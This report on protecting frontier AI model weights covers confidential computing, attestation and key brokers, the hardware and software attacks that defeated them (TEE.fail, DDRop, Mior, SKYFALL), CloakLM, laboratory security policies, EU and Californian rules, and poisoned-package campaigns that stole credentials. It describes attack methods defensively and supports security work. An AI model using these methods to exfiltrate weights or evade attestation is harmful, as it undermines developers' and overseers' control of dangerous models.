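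A stolen model works immediately, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and staff to apply it. However, the method may improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their work requires. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets. At ISL4 and ISL5, laboratories might have to restrict travel, remote work and conversations between colleagues. These restrictions would be a heavy burden because researchers make progress by comparing results.

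### Can laboratories build state-proof protection in time?

The optimists include Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the United States could protect its most important models if it chose to. Supporters can point out that RAND left out measures that needed new research, so most of the work is engineering and money. That argument is reasonable for locks, networks and chips, but weaker for screening outside data, which the SL5 draft describes as an open research problem.

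Sceptics have a stronger case for models in daily use. RAND wrote in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A public service has to stay connected, run on many machines and send out large amounts of text, all of which help a thief. Thiergart herself asked in 2025 whether a laboratory could keep running models for users at SL5. The 2026 draft avoids the problem by keeping everything the public can reach off its network. It would protect models that a laboratory uses internally, but a model on sale would need copies elsewhere with weaker protection.

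The optimists and the sceptics are therefore often talking about different systems. SL5 looks possible, though difficult, for an internal research model, but nobody has yet shown a workable design for a popular public service.

Others worry that security would slow research too much. Thiergart, who wants SL5, said that government-style compartmentalisation would have "prohibitive productivity costs". US security clearances are too slow for the industry, many of its engineers are foreign citizens, and few of them want to move to a remote data centre. Experience on ordinary clusters supports her. The *INTELLECT-3* team bypassed its control plane's checks to save a few seconds per command, while SL4 would hold some code changes for a day. Narrow interfaces could reduce the slowdown by letting many people use a model without being able to copy it, but competing laboratories have little reason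 to be the first to build them.

A review of Greenblatt's proposal, *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, notes that preventing theft could also do harm, because countries might race harder to build powerful AI if they no longer feared theft. The reviewer still thought prevention was probably worthwhile.

The SL5 draft is meant mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The Task Force also hopes to have SL5 ready by 2028 at the earliest.

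## Encrypted memory and attested hardware, 2023 to 2026

RAND's higher security levels call for confidential computing because ordinary encryption stops protecting a model once it runs. A developer can encrypt the weights in storage and on the network, but they must be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. A serving machine holds these readable weights in its chips' memory for as long as the service is up. Anyone who controls the host, meaning the node's operating system or hypervisor, can normally copy them. That includes the cloud provider's administrators and any intruder who escapes from a container, as Wiz did at Replicate.

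Confidential computing aims to let a customer use a machine without trusting whoever runs it. Intel and AMD built it into their server processors first. Nvidia extended it to AI chips with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia offered early access in July 2023 and general access in February 2024.

### From a protected machine to a released key

The processor first creates a confidential virtual machine, using a feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. It makes a temporary key for the virtual machine and encrypts whatever the machine writes to main memory. The hypervisor still starts the machine and allocates its memory, but it can't read the contents.

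The AI chip then has to join the protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the chip loads only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed, and puts a firewall around its memory. The driver inside the virtual machine and the chip agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they send each other. Because the chip can't read the virtual machine's private memory, the two exchange data through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The host can read this area, but the data in it is encrypted. Each message also carries a tamper check tied to a running count, so the host can't alter a message or resend an old one.

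The hardware then signs a statement of which code and settings it is running, a step called attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with and signs it. The AI chip signs a similar report with a key that Nvidia burned into it at the factory. Programs can use the chip only after these reports pass a check.

The owner of the weights can use the same reports to decide who gets the decryption key. The weights arrive encrypted, and the key stays with a broker, a service that the machine's operator should not control. In ordinary Kubernetes, a job requests a secret by presenting its service account, and the broker relies on the control plane to confirm the job's identity, according to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. An intruder who captures the control plane can therefore get the secret.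 With attestation, the broker compares the hardware's signed fingerprints with a list of approved ones and releases the key only if they match. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and passes them to the chip over the encrypted link. If the fingerprints cover the model and the serving program, the same check can also detect an altered model.

### What the operator can still see and stop

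The operator can always cut the power or the network connection, and Nvidia does not try to prevent this. The operator can also see roughly how much data moves and when, and basic readings of the chip's health. According to the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study by IBM and Ohio State University, Nvidia encrypts the commands sent to the chip but not some of the information about the queue that carries them. This probably reveals little about the weights. The study's main criticism is that most of Nvidia's system is secret, so outsiders can't easily check it.

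On Hopper machines, up to eight chips can serve one virtual machine, but they exchange data over unencrypted links. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that an attacker with physical access could intercept that data, though equipment to read Nvidia's proprietary format may be hard to find. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt these links. But *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out that the operator still manages the switch between the chips, and that customers can't verify its routing through attestation.

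None of this protects InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between nodes. A training job like Lablup's, spread over 60 nodes, would have to encrypt that traffic itself or trust the network. It would also have to encrypt each checkpoint before saving it, or readable weights would end up on shared storage.

Software inside the virtual machine can read everything there. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026) therefore treat the virtual machine as a critical part of the system, and warn that an intruder who gets into it also defeats the chip's protection. Attestation shows which program started but doesn't rule out flaws in it, so a vLLM server with one of the faults described earlier would pass the check and remain open to attack.

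### The cost in speed

The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, measured large matrix multiplications on an Nvidia B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how confidential computing slows these chips. With protection on, each instruction to the chip took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one vLLM test with a few users, each step produced one token per user and needed about 185 instructions. The delays added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, so output fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording many instructions and sending them as one. Serving more users at once also spreads the delay over more tokens.

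When several chips work together, they also have to encrypt what they send each other, which takes up 10 to 18% of the speed of those links. Asad and Grunseid compared the same workloads with protection on and off:

| Work on Nvidia B200 chips | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Serving on one chip, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Serving on one chip, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four chips, tuned software | About 1.5% |
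| Serving the same model on eight chips, tuned software | About 3% |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

The single-chip rows come from different models, so the gap between them is approximate. Training loses more speed because the chips constantly exchange results. A 10 to 13% loss would have added six to eight days to Lablup's 55-day run. This estimate excludes the effect of traffic between nodes, which neither team measured.

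Yin and Wang found a larger slowdown, with serving on the B300 losing 13 to 27% of its speed before any fixes. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test, and a small rewrite recovered up to 92% in another, though they couldn't repeat that result before their access to the machine ended. Loading a model with about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for protected machines. The relative slowdown also grows with faster chips, because the calculations speed up but the encrypted link doesn't. The same serving software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300.

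Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which also sells confidential computing, so both teams have a reason to want low overhead figures. But both published poor results for standard software and attributed them to the same cause. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that studies of the older H100 reached similar conclusions. A performance loss of a few percent for serving looks realistic for an operator willing to tune its software, and is small compared with the harm of losing a model to theft.

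### TEE.fail and the memory slot

Main memory is easier to reach than the inside of a chip because it sits on removable modules. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published an attack called TEE.fail. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates.

An interposer is a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker watch the traffic between them. In *TEE.fail* (2026), a summary of the research, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report building their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on Bruce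 Schneier's security blog.

The board captures only encrypted data, but Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. The researchers watched for repeats while the processor of a fully updated machine was signing data, and worked out a secret key that Intel's attestation depends on. With that key, they could sign an attestation report for any software on any computer, protected or not. They also recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest processors, even though AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted data from the hypervisor.

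The researchers showed that they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running work on unprotected GPUs. They didn't have to break into an Nvidia chip to do this. A broker that relied on these attestations would have sent the attacker the key to the weights. One of the tools the researchers defeated was dstack, Phala's software for running protected containers, which Yin and Wang later used for their speed tests.

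The fault is hard to repair because it comes from a deliberate trade-off. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but covered only 512 MB of memory, while the server version uses it to cover up to 1 TB. Intel told the researchers it could not change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

The chip makers replied that such attacks were outside what they had promised to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier position on physical interposers, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no fix. Both companies in effect leave physical security to whoever runs the building. That is a reasonable limit for a guarded data centre, but the customer then has to trust the operator's staff, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary.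 Nvidia had promised more than Intel and AMD, listing protection against interposers on main memory among the goals in a white paper two months before TEE.fail. The paper excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks", but hobbyists can build the interposer used in TEE.fail.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Some blockchain services have started to do this. It prevents someone from running the attack at home, but doesn't stop a technician who works in the approved building.

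### Cheaper boards and software attacks in 2026

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published an attack that uses a board to tamper with memory traffic, which TEE.fail's board could only observe. The new board's parts cost $159, according to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), and an attacker can install it in minutes. The board drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and server processors don't check how recent it is.

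On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to read another customer's protected virtual machine, then undid their changes so its owner wouldn't notice. They also got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as someone else's trusted one. A stricter, optional Intel setting blocks the first attack but not the second. Earlier attacks that changed memory contents worked only on an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

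The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine once and control of the host's software, and can then do everything else remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways to get that access. An attacker who adds the board during delivery would never have to enter the data centre.

Other attacks use only software and need no physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP. When the machine starts, a security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. An attacker who controls the host can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to another device, so the setup appears to succeed but leaves important protections off. The host can then read and change protected virtual machines or forge their attestation. *SKYFALL*, due to appear at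 a security conference in 2027, describes another software attack on AMD processors. The attack recovers protected data from traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

These two attacks undermine confidential computing more directly than the circuit boards do, because confidential computing is meant to withstand a hostile host, but they may be easier to fix. Gu and colleagues note that flaws in this part of the system need prompt firmware and microcode updates. The attestation report includes firmware versions, so a broker can refuse keys to machines that are out of date. This check fails if the attacker can forge the report, so the broker's list of approved versions has to change as soon as a fix appears.

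Another weakness is in how customers connect to a protected machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A customer could check a genuine machine's attestation report and still send encrypted data to a compromised one, because the report proves what software is running but not where. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. An internet standards group is adding formal verification, or mathematical checks of a protocol's design, to its work on a replacement.

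### CloakLM: shuffling the weights

Confidential computing controls who can read a chip's memory, but it leaves the weights in that memory unencrypted. Someone who got around the firewall would find them in large, orderly blocks. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, Georgia Tech, June 2026) proposes scrambling that order. The method needs no special hardware and takes about 300 lines of code in PyTorch and vLLM.

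CloakLM trusts the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, which is nearly the reverse of what confidential computing assumes. It is designed to stop attackers outside that software, such as another machine or chip on the same hardware that can read raw memory, or someone with a device on the link between processor and chip. Such an attacker gets the weights as raw bytes, without the records that show which bytes belong where. The lack of records is normally little obstacle, because PyTorch and vLLM store the layers in order.

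CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters them over the chip's memory in 2 MB pieces, called pages. It keeps a map of the pages so the model still works normally, and it can also reshuffle them from time to time. CloakLM fills the link's spare capacity with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

The researchers tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S chips. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it. They also simulated an attack that reads data on the link, without building the hardware. The rebuilt model, a small program that sorts images into two classes, fell from about 90% accuracy to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

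Running speed did not change measurably on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, as long as reshuffles were at least 1,000 to 1,500 steps apart. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per chip. The dummy traffic added 9 seconds to loading the smallest model and 36 seconds to loading the largest.

The protection is weaker than these results suggest. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, far too many to try. But the numbers on each page are still readable, so an attacker could look for patterns that show which pages belong together, especially if the model is a modified version of a public one. Jain and colleagues tried only the simpler approach. They say their goal is to make theft harder, not impossible.

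The dummy traffic also delays copying only briefly. It raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, but a served model may stay in memory for weeks. CloakLM also does nothing against an intruder who controls the host, because the host stores the map. Wiz gained that kind of control through its container escapes. The method is best suited as an inexpensive addition for operators who already trust their own software but share hardware with others.

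### Which attackers these methods exclude

| Attacker | Confidential computing | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| A curious administrator using ordinary tools | Keeps them out if the customer checks attestation | No protection |
| A remote intruder who controls the host | Designed to keep them out, but *Mior* and *SKYFALL* got through on AMD | No protection |
| Another machine or chip that reads raw memory | Blocks access | Makes the copy hard to use |
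| Someone with tools at the rack | Not reliable, especially if they also control the host | Hinders listening on the link, but doesn't protect attestation keys |
| An intruder inside the protected virtual machine | No protection | No protection |

Confidential computing is most useful against curious administrators and remote intruders. Without it, a single escape from a container can expose every model on the node, whereas an intruder facing it also needs a flaw in the processor's protection. Such flaws are rarer and mostly take specialists to find, but new ones keep appearing, so the operator has to install updates quickly.

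Encrypted memory and attested hardware should not be the main defence against people who can touch the machines. Gu and colleagues point out that opening up an AI chip to read its memory directly is still difficult and may destroy the chip. But TEE.fail and DDRop attacked the ordinary memory next to the processor, so guards, locked racks and checks on deliveries are still necessary. A laboratory that owns its building can provide these itself, while one that rents chips has to rely on the cloud company.

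Laboratories also have to protect the broker. Whoever controls its list of accepted fingerprints could approve a program that exports the weights, and the hardware would correctly attest to that program. Changes to the list need the same two-person approval that RAND recommends for the code around the weights.

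## Security commitments and legal duties, 2024 to 2026

Until about 2023, companies decided on their own whether to pay for measures that protect their models, such as two-person approval, isolated storage and encrypted memory. Governments then began to publish specific advice, and leading laboratories promised to strengthen security as their models became more dangerous. The European Union and California have since made part of this a legal duty.

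### Government guidance

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with six other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, explains how to run an AI system that someone else built. The agencies single out model weights as critical to protect. They recommend limiting access to a small group, requiring two people for any access, and keeping the weights encrypted in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. They also advise operators to inspect imported models in a separate zone before use, to be able to cut all incoming connections in an emergency, and to have outside experts test the system before it goes into service.

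The agencies told operators to assume that an intruder has already got in or soon will. The developers of Ray, vLLM and PyTorch had left internal channels unprotected on the assumption that intruders would not get in.

The NSA (2024) guidance is sound, but it is not binding, and some of it applies only "as feasible". It was written for owners of national-security systems and defence companies that run AI from an outside developer. Those readers do not include the laboratories that train leading models and so hold the weights most worth stealing.

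The NSA's AI security centre planned more guidance on subjects such as model security and incident response, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and their partners recommended using digital signatures for training data and recording where the data came from. CISA's deadline for patching Ray was mandatory, but only for federal civilian agencies.

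### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that links security measures to a model's capabilities. Changes to Anthropic's are the easiest to track because each version lists them.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and has used the third, ASL-3, since May 2025 for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It outlined the planned security measures for ASL-3 in October 2024. Nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the model weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, confirm with a physical security key and get approval for temporary access. The company would also plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder accessed them.

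Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but covers fewer insider threats. SL3 covers insiders, whereas ASL-3 initially excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a state has recruited or coerced. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state.

Anthropic argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning holds if a thief keeps the model private, but a thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy. Measures such as two-person approval hinder insiders even if the policy doesn't cover insiders, so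 the change probably affected what Anthropic promised more than what it did in practice.

### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In February 2026, the company replaced it with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

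Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division. Its security provisions are roughly these:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 or something stronger | Prevent opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
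| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls that even the chief executive can't easily get round |

Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to the last column on its own, but it promises to delay development if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research and can't make a strong case that the model is safe. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its competitors have strong protection and it doesn't.

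The recommendation of SL4 for models that could automate AI research also seems too low. It says that no users, including teams backed by the most capable states, should gain much from stolen weights, but SL4 covers only those states' standard operations. Such a model would surely be one of their top priorities, and those require SL5.

Anthropic sets out its dated security targets in a separate roadmap, as public goals rather than firm commitments. By 1 July 2027, it aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to its internal systems. In October 2026 it added physical security to this goal because it was building its own data centres. In the same roadmap, Anthropic describes AI that automates research as plausible by early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its main security deadline is later.

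One Anthropic project tests how the company could work under extreme security. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months to concentrate on broader security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but these lacked the corresponding physical security. It planned to run some models in isolation soon.

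### Who checks

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether the assessment is adequate. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. About once a year, another firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the security works.

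The July 2026 version now requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report. It also lets the company show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic wanted to keep very sensitive details within a smaller group, which is also good security practice.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI welcomed the extra transparency but noted that it still depends largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about limits to promises the company would not keep, but feared that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

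Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September 2026 essay that, in his company's long reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes the line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in improving AI itself. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt development until it has defined adequate safeguards, which is a firmer commitment than any in Anthropic's current policy. The framework calls for continuing analysis of likely threats and regular audits by outside security firms, but it doesn't use RAND's classes of attacker. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leaders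 decide.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Internal councils review the decisions.

Google and Anthropic roughly agree on the security levels. For the basic weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends preventing opportunistic theft, which is close to RAND's description of SL2, and both companies name SL4 for automated research. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all left themselves room to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google has said that its adoption may depend on what others do.

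### The European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

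| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | The Act binds developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; the code binds those who sign | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Security duty | Name the attackers to be stopped, including insiders and outsiders not backed by a state, and take measures that stop them | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and follow that description |
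| Publication | Full documents go to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | A safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Reporting stolen weights | Within five days | Within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Under the EU code, the theft of model weights is serious enough to report even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 would not require the developer to report such a harmless theft, for example if a state secretly copied a model and only used it for its own research.

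Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific requirements in a document separate from its scaling policy, so California may not be able to enforce everything in that policy.

The penalties also differ greatly in size. The EU can fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. California's limit is $1 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026.

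### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security around the weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

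Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The pretraining delay could last longer if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson describes the delay as a pause in releasing a model, but Anthropic made that decision separately because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

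The delay goes further than a written promise, and it is a sacrifice for a company that had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier. But Amodei's announcement did not define the higher standard, so outsiders can't tell in January whether the company has met it. Training would also begin about six months before Anthropic's target date for its main security improvements. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" and could help to check, but METR and SecureBio specialise in testing what models can do, not in inspecting data centres.

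*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such steps as a first, voluntary move towards the laws Amodei wants. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his proposals include compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a power to block the training of models above certain thresholds unless security improves too. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction, but Lifland thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

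### Should outsiders be able to check?

The strongest reason for public standards is that companies currently set their own targets, judge their own results and can revise both. Anthropic largely agrees, and its policy says that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough. A shared standard would also make it harder for companies to excuse themselves by saying that competitors are doing less.

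Companies object that disclosure helps attackers, and Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting its roadmap. Past attacks on clusters support the objection for specific flaws, since attackers exploited a flaw in LMDeploy within a day of its disclosure. But attackers were also exploiting Ray's lack of a login before anyone had published it, so secrecy doesn't always prevent attacks. A laboratory has good reason to hide which copies of its weights are decoys, but much less reason to hide which class of attacker it can stop or whether an independent team has tried to break in.

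Under Anthropic's procedure for outside reviews, reviewers see a nearly complete report but can publish only their verdict, including any disagreements. They must have no financial interest in the company. The procedure's weakness is that Anthropic rarely has to use it.

The other objection is that fixed lists of measures go out of date quickly. Anthropic dropped them for future models as "overly rigid". For example, the EU code included confidential computing among its measures for protecting weights in July 2025, and TEE.fail defeated it three months later. The code does let a company substitute another measure that achieves the same aim. Simpler measures last longer, and the NSA's 2024 advice on two-person control and separate storage is still good.

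A standard could therefore require a few basic protections that are unlikely to become outdated, name the attackers that a company must be able to stop, and let the company choose its other methods. Someone would still have to judge whether those methods work. According to Anthropic's policy, there are no established organisations or procedures for reviewing its risk reports. An inspector of model-weight security would also need to understand chips, networks and state espionage.

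## Poisoned packages, stolen keys and AI run on victims' machines, 2022 to 2026

Laboratories' security commitments mostly concern outsiders who break in and insiders who abuse their access. An attacker may also be able to take over a cluster without exploiting a flaw in it, because a cluster runs the software its owner installs and accepts commands from anyone with a valid key. Attackers can hide malicious code in a package that the owner will download, or steal a key from somewhere less well guarded, such as a developer's laptop. The two methods overlap, because most of the poisoned packages described here were tools for stealing keys.

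### The false torchtriton package

Python programmers install most of their software packages from PyPI with a tool called pip, which automatically fetches any other packages those depend on. In December 2022 an attacker exploited this to reach users of PyTorch's nightly builds, the unfinished versions its developers release for testing.

PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. In an attack known as dependency confusion, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Pip gave PyPI's version precedence over the genuine one, according to PyTorch's notice about the attack.

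Anyone who installed a PyTorch nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the false package. Its code ran only if a program loaded the Triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default. The code collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, along with the user's SSH keys and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It sent this data out in DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up internet addresses. It skipped files larger than about 100 KB, so it could not take a language model.

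Users of PyTorch's stable version were unaffected. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims could not check this, so they still had good reason to replace their keys. PyTorch replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious package and hand over the old name.

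### TeamPCP and the poisoned scanner

In 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked packages on a much larger scale. It started with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Some projects run Trivy automatically before each release, on machines that also hold the keys for publishing the release.

TeamPCP stole an access token from Trivy's release system in late February. Trivy's team disclosed the theft on 1 March but replaced only some of its credentials, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*. On 19 March the group used its remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component to malicious code, so projects that requested a version they trusted received that code instead. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to other developer tools,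 then to the Python package LiteLLM on 24 March and to Telnyx, a library for a communications service, on 27 March.

LiteLLM passes a program's requests to whichever company's language model the developer chooses, so a machine that runs it may hold keys to several AI services. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three causes of the attack in *Security Townhall Updates*. Their release system did not require a specific version of Trivy, it ran every step of a release in one shared environment, and it kept the publishing keys in that environment permanently. The poisoned scanner could therefore read the keys, and the attackers used them to upload two LiteLLM versions of their own.

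The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. They encrypted what they found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Willison (2026) also lists command histories and cryptocurrency wallets as targets.

LiteLLM wrote that the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, which is probably more accurate because PyPI runs the site. People and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times in that period. PyPI estimated from the normal download rate that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version instead of one specified in advance. There must be fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

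The malicious code was discovered largely by luck. Trend Micro described a bug that made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machine. Without the bug, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The malicious Telnyx versions stayed available for three hours and 42 minutes.

### Lightning and Mistral AI

On 30 April attackers published two malicious versions of Lightning, a framework that simplifies training with PyTorch. The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers considered them part of Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign that had hit packages related to SAP the day before. Training code loads Lightning, so an infected copy could run on the cluster as well as on a developer's laptop.

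Reinhardt's *Mini Shai-Hulud hit PyTorch Lightning* reports that the two versions of PyTorch Lightning that stole credentials were available for 42 minutes. Lightning has 11.6 million downloads a month, or about 11,000 every 42 minutes. If nearly half of those were of the newest version, as with LiteLLM, there were roughly 5,000 malicious downloads.

The largest wave came on 11 May. TeamPCP published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages in five hours, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm*. TeamPCP could work this fast because the code was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm stole a developer's credentials and then added itself to every package those credentials could change, according to OSV's *Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)* (2026).

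One victim was Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Attackers replaced the packages that its customers use to connect to its models, and each malicious release stayed up for about three hours. The JavaScript version did not work because it referred to a missing file. The Python version stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and API keys, which programs use as passwords for online services. On machines in certain regions, it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack.

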